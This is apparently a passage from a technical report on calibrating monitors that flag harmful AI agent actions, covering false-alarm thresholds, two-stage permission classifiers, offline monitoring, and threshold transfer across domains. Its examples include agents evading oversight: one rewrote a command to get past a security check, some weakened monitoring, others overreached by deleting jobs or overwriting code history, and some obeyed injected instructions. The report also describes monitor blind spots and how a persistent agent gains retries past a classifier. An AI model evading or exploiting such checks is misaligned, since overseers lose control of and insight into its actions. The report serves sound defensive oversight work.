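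Only the AgentDojo monitors were meant to detect an agent doing harm. The other monitors predicted whether a message described a high-stakes situation, whether a model would refuse a request, or whether a browser agent would fail its task. In the table, "detected" refers to these events, and a false alarm is an alarm raised when the event was absent. The first two rows show the combined monitor, and the last two show the monitor that used only activations.

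| Setting | Independent calibration units | AUROC | 5% budget: false alarms / detected | 10% budget: false alarms / detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages (Models Under Pressure) | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| Refusals (LASR) | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| Obeyed injections (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
| Failed browser tasks (ST-WebAgentBench) | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

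Gao had decided in advance that a useful monitor should detect at least 80% at both budgets, but none did. The failures have different causes and need different remedies.

The browser test had too few examples, with 23 harmless templates when a 10% budget requires 29. More templates would solve this.

In the refusal test, Gao could use 372 units to set the thresholds at the 12th-highest and 28th-highest scores, and false alarms stayed within both budgets. But many refusals scored no higher than ordinary requests, so the monitor still missed more than a fifth of them. Even with no safety margin, the activations-only monitor detected only 75% of refusals at a 5% threshold. Using more of the data for calibration did not solve the problem, so this operator would need a better monitor. Some test requests had appeared in the training data, but the results were similar on the 762 that had not.

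The small calibration set accounts for part of the gap between the high-stakes test's AUROC of 0.957 and its 64% detection rate, so overlap can't be the full explanation. With 69 units, only the highest score could serve as the threshold for the 5% budget, and the actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%. The looser threshold for the 10% budget detected 74% and still produced only 2.3% false alarms. With more examples, the company behind such a monitor could have certified a similar threshold for its 5% budget.

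On AgentDojo, the threshold for the 10% false-alarm budget was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores. The calculation gave 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 8.9%, but 14 of the 75 harmless test cases (18.7%) raised an alarm. If the calibration and test cases had been independent draws from one population, the probability of 14 or more alarms would have been about 0.2%. Gao concludes that the population changed between calibration and test.

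Dependence between cases may also explain part of the overshoot. AgentDojo creates its cases by pairing user tasks with injected goals, so several cases can share a user task. If those cases tend to get similar scores, 100 cases provide less evidence than 100 independent ones would, and a large overshoot is less surprising. Gao kept user tasks from appearing in both the calibration and test sets, which prevents leakage but doesn't make the cases within each set independent.

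The false-alarm rate also depended on how cases were counted. An AgentDojo case counted as a false alarm if any harmless attempt among its ten raised one. When Gao used only the first attempt and recomputed the thresholds, the combined monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% budget fell from 20% to 11.8%. An average can also hide differences between tasks. At the 5% budget, both of the text-only monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the Slack messaging tool, where its false-alarm rate was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall.

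These tests can't show how often monitors fail in general. Both agent tests used activations from one layer of the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. AgentDojo covered one type of attack in four groups of tasks, some with very few cases, and the browser test covered a single application. Both also fell short of targets Gao had set beforehand, with 38 harmful test cases instead of 40 in AgentDojo and 28 harmless test templates instead of 29 in the browser test. In the high-stakes and refusal tests, Gao had seen earlier results on the same benchmarks. The arithmetic behind the missing browser threshold does not depend on these limitations.

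### Launching without enough examples

Other calibration methods also set no threshold when the data can't support one. For instance, the procedure in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) returns an empty result in that case. This avoids overstating what the data supports, but an operator who has to launch anyway is left with a monitor that never raises an alarm. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) points out that a policy of always abstaining trivially satisfies an error guarantee, so a guarantee alone doesn't show that a method is useful.

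Twenty-three independent examples still support weaker claims. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest of the 23 scores, the false-alarm rate will be about 4% on average. The operator can be 95% confident that it is below 12.2%, 91% confident that it is below 10%, and 69% confident that it is below 5%. Tong and colleagues advise anyone with too small a sample to accept a larger false-alarm budget or less confidence. Refusing to act at 91% confidence because the plan called for 95% would make sense only if exceeding the budget had very serious consequences.

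The harm from setting a threshold too low depends on what an alarm does. If alarms only send tasks to reviewers, who stop at 20 a day, the queue may grow longer than they can handle, but they can rank the tasks and review the top 20. If alarms halt customers' tasks, a false-alarm rate of 12% would interrupt about 240 harmless tasks a day. An operator should therefore apply the stricter standard to automatic blocking and can start review earlier.

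Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples, with people reviewing everything until they have been collected. The company can't do this because it has 2,000 tasks a day and can review only 20. Labelling just 1,000 tasks would take 50 days.

Collecting enough *scores* is much faster. The company can review 20 of its 2,000 daily tasks, which gives it a 1% budget, and the 299 tasks it needs arrive in less than four hours. A company with the same reviewers and ten times the traffic would have a 0.1% budget and need about ten times as many tasks, but the wait would be the same because tasks would arrive ten times as fast. At 95% confidence, the wait in days is about 3 divided by the number of reviews per day, provided that the tasks are independent and harmless.

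When tasks are repetitive, the operator needs different tasks, because waiting for more runs doesn't help. Gao's browser test needed six more harmless templates to set a 10% threshold and 36 more to set a 5% one. Staff could write that many templates, but the templates may not resemble customers' real tasks.

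## Coding agents, where harmless activity has been measured

An operator short of harmless examples may look to coding agents, because their developers have run them on real work and counted the false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in unusual detail the classifier that replaces permission prompts in the company's coding agent. An operator can borrow only the design and the measured error rates, not a threshold, because the classifier answers yes or no and its strictness depends on the wording of its instructions.

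### Which actions the classifier checks

Most actions never reach the classifier. File reads, text searches and other tool calls that change nothing run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control, the software that records changes to code. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Users can add exemptions, but auto mode suspends the broadest ones, such as permission to run any Python program.

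The check has two stages, and the same language model runs both. In the first, the model follows an instruction to "err on the side of blocking" and gives a one-word answer. If it would allow the action, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second answer decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic uses the slower reasoning only on the few that don't.

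The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve something dangerous, and the results that tools return, which might contain planted instructions. Anthropic also tested a version without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it produced benign triggers. Without the users' requests, it blocked things they had plainly asked for.

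### The error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents. For dangerous actions, it used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to the wrong place.

| | False alarms on real tool calls | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
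| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

For every 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage flags 850 and the second clears all but 40 of them. The second stage also clears about one in nine of the real dangerous actions that the first stage caught, but precision still improves. A flag from the first stage multiplies the odds that a call is dangerous by about 11, while a block by the full system multiplies them by about 208.

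The second stage can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage allowed, so the first stage has to flag actions liberally. This helps an operator without a baseline, because if the first stage flags 12% of harmless actions instead of 8.5% and the second stage clears the extra ones, the operator needs more computing but no more reviewers. The operator still has to measure the false-alarm rate after the second stage.

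The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30% if the cases are independent. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to compare designs, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new cases. The set contains only overreach that somebody noticed, either when an employee refused the action or when someone flagged it later.

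The 40 blocks in 10,000 calls give an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5% for the false-alarm rate. The real uncertainty is larger because calls from the same session resemble each other. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the blocked calls were harmless.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes), and the agent overwrites the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

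*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found far worse results on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim is clear but the limits of what the agent may touch are not. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the test's counts for 253 actions in maintenance work, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches of code. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones (20%). Many of the misses were file edits, which skip the classifier.

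The researchers chose these tasks to be hard and relied on a language model for most of the labelling, so the results don't contradict a rate of 0.4% on ordinary work. But the false-alarm rate was about 50 times higher for the same product doing the same broad kind of work. A false-alarm rate measured elsewhere may therefore not hold for an operator whose agents do a different mix of tasks.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, after a two-week pilot in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, so the gain didn't come only from patching known examples. However, Anthropic published no new false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change also made the classifier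 block more harmless work.

In another evaluation, none of 720 prompt injections against three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without additional safeguards.

### Why a false alarm costs little

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer route without working around the block. The session stops for a human only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total, and if no human is available, the program ends. According to Anthropic, a false alarm therefore leads to a single retry, and the agent usually finds another way.

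A false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action would be too high for the company in the running example if every alarm went to a reviewer. With 12 independent checks per task, about 4.7% of harmless tasks, or 94 a day, would raise an alarm, but the company's reviewers can examine only 20 a day. Anthropic can accept this rate because the agent handles most of the false alarms itself.

Letting an agent continue after a refusal also gives a misbehaving agent more chances. If each harmful attempt independently has a 17% chance of getting past the classifier, an agent that keeps trying has a 43% chance of succeeding before a third refusal stops it. Attempts at the same goal are probably related, so the true figure may be lower, but agents do sometimes look for a way round a block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an agent that faced a malfunctioning security check and rewrote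 a routine command so that the check would not recognise it, though auto mode blocked that command.

### From tool calls to sessions

If a session contains 200 independent checks, each with a 0.4% false-alarm rate, the classifier will wrongly block something in 55% of sessions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports a much lower figure at one customer, the software company Gusto, where a team found a refusal in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. That figure includes correct refusals, so the share of sessions with a false alarm may be lower still.

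The simplest explanation is that fewer calls reach the classifier. If it checked 26 calls per session, we would expect 10% of sessions to have a false alarm. A session of 200 calls could easily contain so few checks, since file reads and most edits skip the classifier. But this explanation works only if 0.4% is a share of checked calls. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls in its test included exempt ones. If they did, the rate already reflects the exemptions.

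The refusal rate in OpenAI's equivalent system depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Its coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. When Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent decides whether to allow it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with 10,000 internal actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to review, which refuses seven. Refusals are about 1% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. After a refusal, Codex finds a safer route in four of the seven cases and asks the user in the other three.

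Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewing agent on requests that users had approved themselves, and it approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% is a false-alarm rate only if the users were right to approve those requests, which is doubtful given how readily people approve prompts. The agent's detection rates, such as 90.3% for overreach, come from synthetic cases, so an operator can't fairly compare them with Anthropic's 83% on real ones.

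Clustering could also explain the low figure at Gusto. At 0.4% per call, a session of 200 calls averages 0.8 false alarms. If a few kinds of work set off the classifier repeatedly, one session in ten could have about eight false alarms and the rest none.

Anthropic's employees may also give agents riskier work than Gusto's do. One Gusto engineer works in sessions of about twenty minutes and turns off auto mode for sensitive work on live systems, which removes some of the calls most likely to cause a refusal. Gusto also filters its agents' calls to outside services before auto mode checks them. The classifier may have changed between the two measurements, and some of the transcripts may come from sessions that didn't use auto mode.

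Vorwerck doesn't give the numbers of checked calls and refusals per session, which would help to tell these explanations apart. An operator who wants to predict interruptions should record both from the start.

### Monitoring after the work is done

Both companies also run offline monitors, which read the record of an agent's work afterwards. OpenAI's monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the full record, including the agent's written reasoning, within 30 minutes of a session ending. Over five months, it raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of runs, or about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), no real conversation reached the top severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming.

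The alert count sets an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, but OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in open-ended real work. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, and it caught every attack in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes. OpenAI acknowledges that this test is easier than real work in several respects. Less than 0.1% of traffic is outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local setups, but that could still mean up to 10,000 runs in every 10 million.

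Anthropic's coverage has been less even. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the sampling rates the company disclosed. One monitor checked 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. A second stage removed false positives and passed about 50 runs a week to human reviewers. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If each request is sampled independently at that rate, the monitor has an 18% chance of checking at least one request in a run of 100.

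In another incident, an agent that the monitoring did not cover deleted many computing jobs, and staff learned of it from the damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

Published rates of misbehaviour also depend on the unit. Anthropic's monitoring of Fable 5.1 found the agent circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions in a public dataset. The difference in units could explain the gap between these rates. If a session has 200 completions, and each has an independent 0.01% chance of misbehaviour, about 2% of sessions will contain at least one case. The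 studies used different models and definitions, so the match with 1.9% may be a coincidence, but an operator who used the per-completion rate as a per-session rate could be wrong by a factor of 200.

### What outsiders can check

The research organisation GovAI examined what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about offline monitoring and concluded, in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, that outsiders cannot judge how well either system works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human after later filters discard some. OpenAI's monitoring caught every case that employees reported, but this means little if employees notice only the obvious ones.

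Anthropic's auto mode had a miss rate of 6.6% at the first stage and 17% after the later filter, so reporting only the first stage would have substantially understated the miss rate.

GovAI recommends that companies report the share of activity they monitor in each kind of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. It also asks that the synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators could test whether agents can make their own traffic bypass monitoring. An operator would learn much more about detection from the figures on GovAI's list, but the list doesn't include the false-alarm rate on harmless work, which the operator would need to borrow a threshold.

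### What belongs to coding

False alarms do little harm in coding, in large part because of the environment the agent works in. Anthropic can let the agent edit project files unchecked because version control keeps a reviewable record. OpenAI can leave 93% of actions in its illustration unreviewed because they stay inside a sandbox. A coding agent blocked from running one command can often reach the same result with another, whereas a financial agent blocked from making a payment may have no other way to pay the bill.

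Users of coding agents can also supply labels. Some of Anthropic's 52 real cases come from employees who recognised an overreaching action and refused it. Customers of a browser or financial agent may be less able to recognise such actions, though experts can miss them too. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Two-stage screening depends less on the setting. A browser agent's monitor could also use a loose first check and a careful second one, though the operator would have to measure the error rates again. Exempting harmless actions could work elsewhere, but the list of exempt actions would need to change. An agent can leak a password by putting it in the address of a web page it opens, even though opening a page may look as safe as reading a file. Anthropic's synthetic attacks include this trick, and Claude Code sends web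 requests to the classifier.

The classifier also needs a definition of what the user trusts. By default, Claude Code trusts only the code repository the user is working in. A browser agent has no obvious equivalent, because an ordinary task may involve a shop that neither the user nor the operator has dealt with before.

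## When a threshold from one domain can be used in another

Suppose the company in the running example already runs a coding agent, and its monitor raises an alarm on any task that scores above 60. Over months of harmless coding work, about 1% of tasks have triggered an alarm. When the company launches its browser agent, it has no browser scores and has to decide whether to use the same threshold.

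### The monitor, the threshold and the budget

The company can reuse the monitor (the program and its instructions) without reusing the threshold. The monitor is still useful if it ranks harmful browser tasks above harmless ones, but the threshold is right only if about 1% of harmless browser tasks also score above 60, which is a much stronger requirement.

A monitor can distinguish attacks from harmless runs in two domains, yet raise false alarms at very different rates in each. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo and 0.82 on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent runs, without being trained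 on either. But the same rule for raising alarms flagged 3.8% of harmless runs on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift. Part of the gap arises because 27% of AgentDrift's harmless runs are designed to be hard to tell from attacks.

The alarm budget depends on reviewers' time and the consequences of errors, not on scores, so the company should recalculate it for each agent. A team with time for 20 reviews a day can handle a false-alarm rate of 4% on 500 coding tasks a day, but only 1% on 2,000 browser tasks a day.

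### The premises

The argument for keeping 60 needs five premises, and a move from coding to another kind of agent can break any of them.

The monitor and the kind of input it reads must be the same in both domains. A new version of the underlying model or a reworded prompt can shift every score, and so can a change in the input. A shell command usually shows what it will do, but a browser agent may click at a position on a screenshot, which means little without the page. A build agent runs the same kinds of command as a coding agent, but a stranger's bug report may have started its task, leaving no messages from a trusted user to compare its actions with. A payment call states the amount and the recipient, but not whether the customer owes that recipient money, which is recorded elsewhere.

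The alarm unit must also be the same, including its usual length. At the same threshold, a browser task with 12 checks will usually raise more false alarms than a coding task with five. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a factory maintenance monitor that checks whether an AI agent's estimate of a machine's remaining life is physically plausible. In one configuration, a threshold computed from single windows of sensor data, and meant to flag 5% of them, flagged 14%. The monitor compares each window with earlier accepted ones, so one wrong rejection can lead to more. Calibrating on whole machine histories instead gave a rate of 3.4%.

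Harmless scores must have the same upper tail in both domains. Their averages can differ, because only the share of harmless tasks scoring above the threshold of 60 affects the false-alarm rate. This premise is the most likely to fail, because actions that are rare and suspicious in one job are routine in another. A coding agent seldom types a password into a website, but a browser agent may do it several times a day. Sending money to an outside account would be alarming in a coding session but is a payment agent's job. Build agents routinely use stored credentials and publish software, which may have been rare in the harmless work used to tune a monitor on a developer's laptop.

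For a threshold to work in another domain, harmful actions there must still score above it. A coding agent that wipes a database does something visibly drastic, but a payment agent that pays a forged invoice makes the same call as one that pays a real invoice, so the monitor may give the forged payment a low score.

Finally, errors and reviews must have comparable costs in the two domains. These costs determine whether the error rates are acceptable, though they don't affect the rates themselves. A wrongly blocked payment usually costs more than a wrongly blocked command. If a miss costs ten times as much in the new domain and a review costs the same, the company should lower the minimum probability of harm that triggers a review to about a tenth of its previous value.

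For build agents the doubtful premises are the inputs and the upper tail. For browser and payment agents all five are doubtful.

### How far the false-alarm rate can move

If the monitor and the unit are the same, the company can put a limit on the damage. Let P be the distribution of harmless scores in the old domain and Q the distribution in the new one. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of scores. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no scores in common. "All scores above τ" is one such set, so the two domains' false-alarm rates can't differ by more than this distance:

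new false-alarm rate ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives this bound for conformal thresholds, where α is an average over possible calibration sets. With a distance of 0.05, the guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 6%, and the company's 20 false alarms a day could become 120. The actual rate can come close to that limit. Suppose 95% of browser tasks score just like coding tasks, and the other 5% are of a new kind, such as resetting passwords, that always scores above 60. The false-alarm rate is then 5.95%.

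Much smaller distances matter too. Bista and colleagues give the example of an email filter that sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A distance of 0.005 is enough to allow the rate to rise to 1.5%, at which the filter sends 750.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If coding tasks received only even scores and browser tasks only odd ones, spread evenly from 0 to 99, the total variation distance would be 1, but the two false-alarm rates would differ by at most two percentage points at any threshold. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) uses a tighter measure, the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (0.02 in this example).

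Neither distance helps much on launch day, because the company needs harmless browser scores to estimate it. Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate total variation without knowing the formulas for both distributions. The Kolmogorov distance is easier, but it needs a lot of data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a standard inequality for the error in a cumulative curve estimated from m independent examples. With confidence 1 − δ, the error is at most:

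√( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

The company would need about 18,400 harmless tasks to know the browser curve to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, but only 299 to set a 1% threshold from scratch. The bound therefore helps explain how transfer fails, but an operator with enough tasks to measure the distance well would have no reason to borrow a threshold.

### When harmless scores run lower

The false-alarm guarantee still holds in the new domain if the share of harmless tasks above the threshold is no larger there than in the original domain. The two distributions can otherwise differ by any amount.

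An operator with several older agents can make a borrowed threshold more likely to keep false alarms within budget by using the highest of those agents' thresholds. At that threshold, the false-alarm rate is within budget in every old domain, so it is also within budget for any mixture of them. If the older agents did coding, email and spreadsheet tasks, and the new agent's harmless work resembles a mixture of these, the operator doesn't need to know the proportions. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of task that none of the older agents did.

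A high threshold lowers detection. If monitor A from the first table keeps its threshold of 46 in a new domain where every score is half as large, no harmless task raises an alarm, because the highest harmless score falls from 72 to 36. But only one harmful task still raises an alarm, with a score that falls from 93 to 46.5. Detection drops from 80% to 20%, and the company sees only that the monitor raises few alarms.

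### Reweighting the old examples

If the new domain has the same kinds of task as the old one but in different proportions, the company can correct the old calibration set instead of discarding it. It weights each example by that kind of task's share of the new domain divided by its share of the old one, then uses the weighted quantile of the scores as the threshold.

Suppose 100 of the company's 1,000 harmless coding tasks involved reading web pages. Four of those 100 scored above the threshold of 60, as did six of the other 900, for an overall false-alarm rate of 1%. If 80% of the browser agent's tasks involve web pages, the same threshold would give a false-alarm rate of about 3.3%. To correct this, the company gives each web task a weight of 8 and each of the rest a weight of about 0.22, which raises the threshold.

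Reweighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 examples to about 155, by the usual formula (the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights). The new threshold depends almost entirely on the one or two highest scores among 100 web tasks. Reweighting also assumes that web tasks get the same scores in both domains, and it cannot account for tasks that never occurred in the old domain, because there are no examples to weight.

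To calculate the weights, the company needs data from the new domain, but not labels. Correia and Louizos note that this data is often easy to collect, and they offer a way to learn the weights directly from it. But their methods address problems in which computing the score requires the correct answer, and a monitor's score can be computed without it. Once the browser agent has run, the company has real browser scores, and if harm is rare it can set the threshold at a quantile of those instead. Reweighting is therefore most useful before launch, when the company knows what customers will ask for, perhaps from a waiting list or from requests to human staff, but the agent hasn't done the work.

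Old data can also supplement a small amount of new data. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) describes a method for training a classifier on both. The method does better than using the new data alone if the old domain is related, and just as well if it is unrelated. But it may exceed the false-alarm limit by an amount that shrinks only with the square root of the number of harmless examples from the new domain, however much old data is available.

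### What happened when researchers moved thresholds

When Tehabsim and colleagues moved thresholds from curated instructions to real users' prompts, their main detector, MTK, exceeded its 5% budget, as did at least one other detector. The table shows results for all five detectors on Llama-2, tested on two collections of real prompts, ToxicChat and WildChat. "Detection" is the average over twelve families of jailbreak.

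| Detector | False alarms, ToxicChat | False alarms, WildChat | Detection, curated threshold | Detection, threshold from real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 20.0% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Supervised probe | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 9.6% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 15.6% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

The last two columns show why a borrowed threshold can look better than it is. MTK seemed to catch nearly every attack, but only because its threshold was so low that it also flagged a fifth or more of ordinary prompts. An operator who tested the borrowed threshold only on attacks would not have seen these false alarms.

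Across four language models, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the budget on WildChat. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, whose threshold was too high. Recalibrating it on real prompts raised average detection from 3.7% to 9.4%.

Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly. This suggests that old examples from real users with their own purposes are more useful to a new operator than examples that cover the same topics. Another problem was that the curated instructions came from a dataset that had supplied some of the harmless examples used to build MTK and the supervised probe, and both detectors scored these instructions lower than real prompts. A company that calibrates a monitor on examples like those the monitor's developers used may be making the same mistake.

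A threshold can fail to carry over even when the broad kinds of task stay the same. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a guardrail for agents that process email. It flags replies that copy text from the records an agent has read, since a copied instruction might hijack the next agent. Xiao set the threshold on 192 legitimate replies for each of two agent models, allowing at most three alarms, and got none. On 192 new replies per model, with the same four kinds of task but different request templates and record formats, the guardrail flagged 15 (7.8%) for GPT-6 Luna and 69 (35.9%) for GPT-6.1 Sol. For Luna, it caught only one of the 19 replies that did pass on an attacker's instructions, compared with 11 at its default threshold.

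The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 templates. If each template counts as one example, zero alarms is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 12%, so a small calibration set could explain the 7.8% but not the 35.9%. Xiao changed the templates and the record formats together, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the failure. In an earlier version, where the calibration and test replies shared templates, the threshold raised no false alarms but missed all 13 successful attacks.

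Replacing the model behind an agent can invalidate a threshold even if the users, tasks and monitor stay the same. In some of the legitimate tasks, the agent had to quote a record or reuse it as a template. Sol did this correctly in 93 of 96 cases and Luna in 30, and at the default threshold the guardrail flagged every correct reply. Sol therefore caused more benign triggers than Luna because it completed more of these tasks correctly.

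A detector can still rank cases well in a new domain when its old threshold no longer works there. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a language model switch to an attacker's chosen behaviour. The detector uses a common way of speeding up a large model, in which a small model drafts each answer and the large one accepts or rejects the drafted words. When a backdoor activates, the large model usually rejects more of them, so a low acceptance rate raises an alarm. In ordinary use, the average acceptance rate ranged from about 68% for summaries to 83% for maths problems. The AUROC was 1.00 for maths, 0.98 for chat, 0.97 for code and 0.87 for summaries, so the acceptance rate helped identify active backdoors in all four domains, though less reliably in summaries. But a threshold just below the normal range for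 maths would flag many harmless summaries. Wen and colleagues don't report how many, and they recommend calibrating on recent traffic from the service itself.

The closest evidence on agents comes from the other detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested. They trained each one on four of AgentDrift's five domains (coding, web, banking, email and medical) and applied it to the fifth, where every tool was new. They had set the thresholds to catch 80% of the training attacks, not to meet a false-alarm budget, but a shift in the scores for harmless activity affects both kinds of threshold. One detector, which turns the text of each step into a numerical summary, had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% when no domain was new. On a new domain, it either raised more false alarms or missed more attacks, and an operator could not have guessed which from the domain's name. The false-alarm rate rose to 4.6%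 for medical tasks, 4.9% for coding and 10.6% for web tasks, while detection fell from about 80% to 35% in banking and 62% in email.

Another detector counted how often the agent called each tool. Its false-alarm rate was between 12% and 32% on familiar domains and between 50% and 72% on new ones. A much simpler detector ignored tool names and used features such as the number of steps. Its threshold carried over in four of the five domains, but its false-alarm rate was 28% even before the transfer, so the threshold was of little use to begin with.

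Abbasi and colleagues also reset the thresholds using 200 unlabelled runs from the new domain, which lowered the tool-counting detector's average false-alarm rate to between 22% and 31%. A detector that read the sequence of tool calls caught only 12% to 27% of attacks with its reset threshold when 2% of runs were attacks. If a monitor no longer ranks tasks well in the new domain, resetting its threshold with new scores can restore the number of alarms without improving the ranking.

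A threshold calibrated under one set of conditions sometimes works under another. Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated their monitor on simulated machines running under steady conditions, then used it on machines whose conditions kept switching. The false-alarm rate averaged 4.0%, within the 5% target, and reached 6.1% in the worst of ten repetitions. They still conclude that the calibration data must come from the conditions in which the monitor will be used, because their guarantee does not cover the mismatched case.

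None of these studies moved a threshold from a working coding agent to a working browser or payment agent. AgentDrift is synthetic, and the jailbreak and backdoor detectors don't evaluate actions. But the failures appeared across very different monitors, and several came from smaller changes than the one the company is considering.

### A test for the first few hours

A bad transfer often shows up quickly. If the borrowed threshold gives 1% false alarms, the first 300 harmless browser tasks should produce about three. The binomial probability of 12 or more is about 6 in 100,000, so if the company sees 12, it should conclude that the threshold doesn't fit browser tasks.

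The test takes little time because reviewers read only the alarms, and they can read twelve in a day. They do have to read them, because a planted web page could hijack a dozen tasks, and those alarms would show that the monitor works. They should also check where the alarms came from. If all twelve came from one customer repeating one errand, they are closer to one unexpected event than to twelve, and an exception for that errand may be better than a new threshold.

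It is best to choose the cut-off before the test. If the company rejects the threshold at eight or more alarms in 300 tasks, it will wrongly reject a correct threshold about 1% of the time. It will detect a true rate of 4% more than nine times in ten, but a true rate of 2% only about a quarter of the time. A doubled rate takes longer to detect, though reviewers will soon notice the increase at 40 false alarms a day. If staff check the count after every task and stop as soon as it looks too high, they will reject correct thresholds more than about 1% of the time.

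Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Three alarms in 300 tasks is the 1% rate the company hoped for, but a true rate of 2% would produce three or fewer alarms about 15% of the time. It would take 299 independent harmless tasks with no alarms to give 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%, and by then the company has enough scores to set its own threshold.

If the true alarm rate were 1%, the chance of no alarms in 600 tasks would be about 0.2%, so a monitor that raises none in that many tasks probably has a threshold higher than the budget requires. The number of alarms doesn't show whether the monitor detects harmful tasks. To check that, staff have to run known harmful tasks in the browser and see whether they score above 60.

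### Auto mode outside Claude Code

Anthropic has made a transfer of this kind on a large scale. On 22 October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It put the announcement at the top of its August article about Claude Code, and noted there that the article's data is specifically for Claude Code.

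Anthropic says it used its findings from testing Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across all its products. The classifier gives a verdict rather than a score, so Anthropic transferred the monitor and the strictness built into its instructions, not a numerical threshold. The published false-alarm rate of 0.4% comes from its employees' coding agents. Anthropic may also have measured false alarms in the other apps, but the article gives no figures for them.

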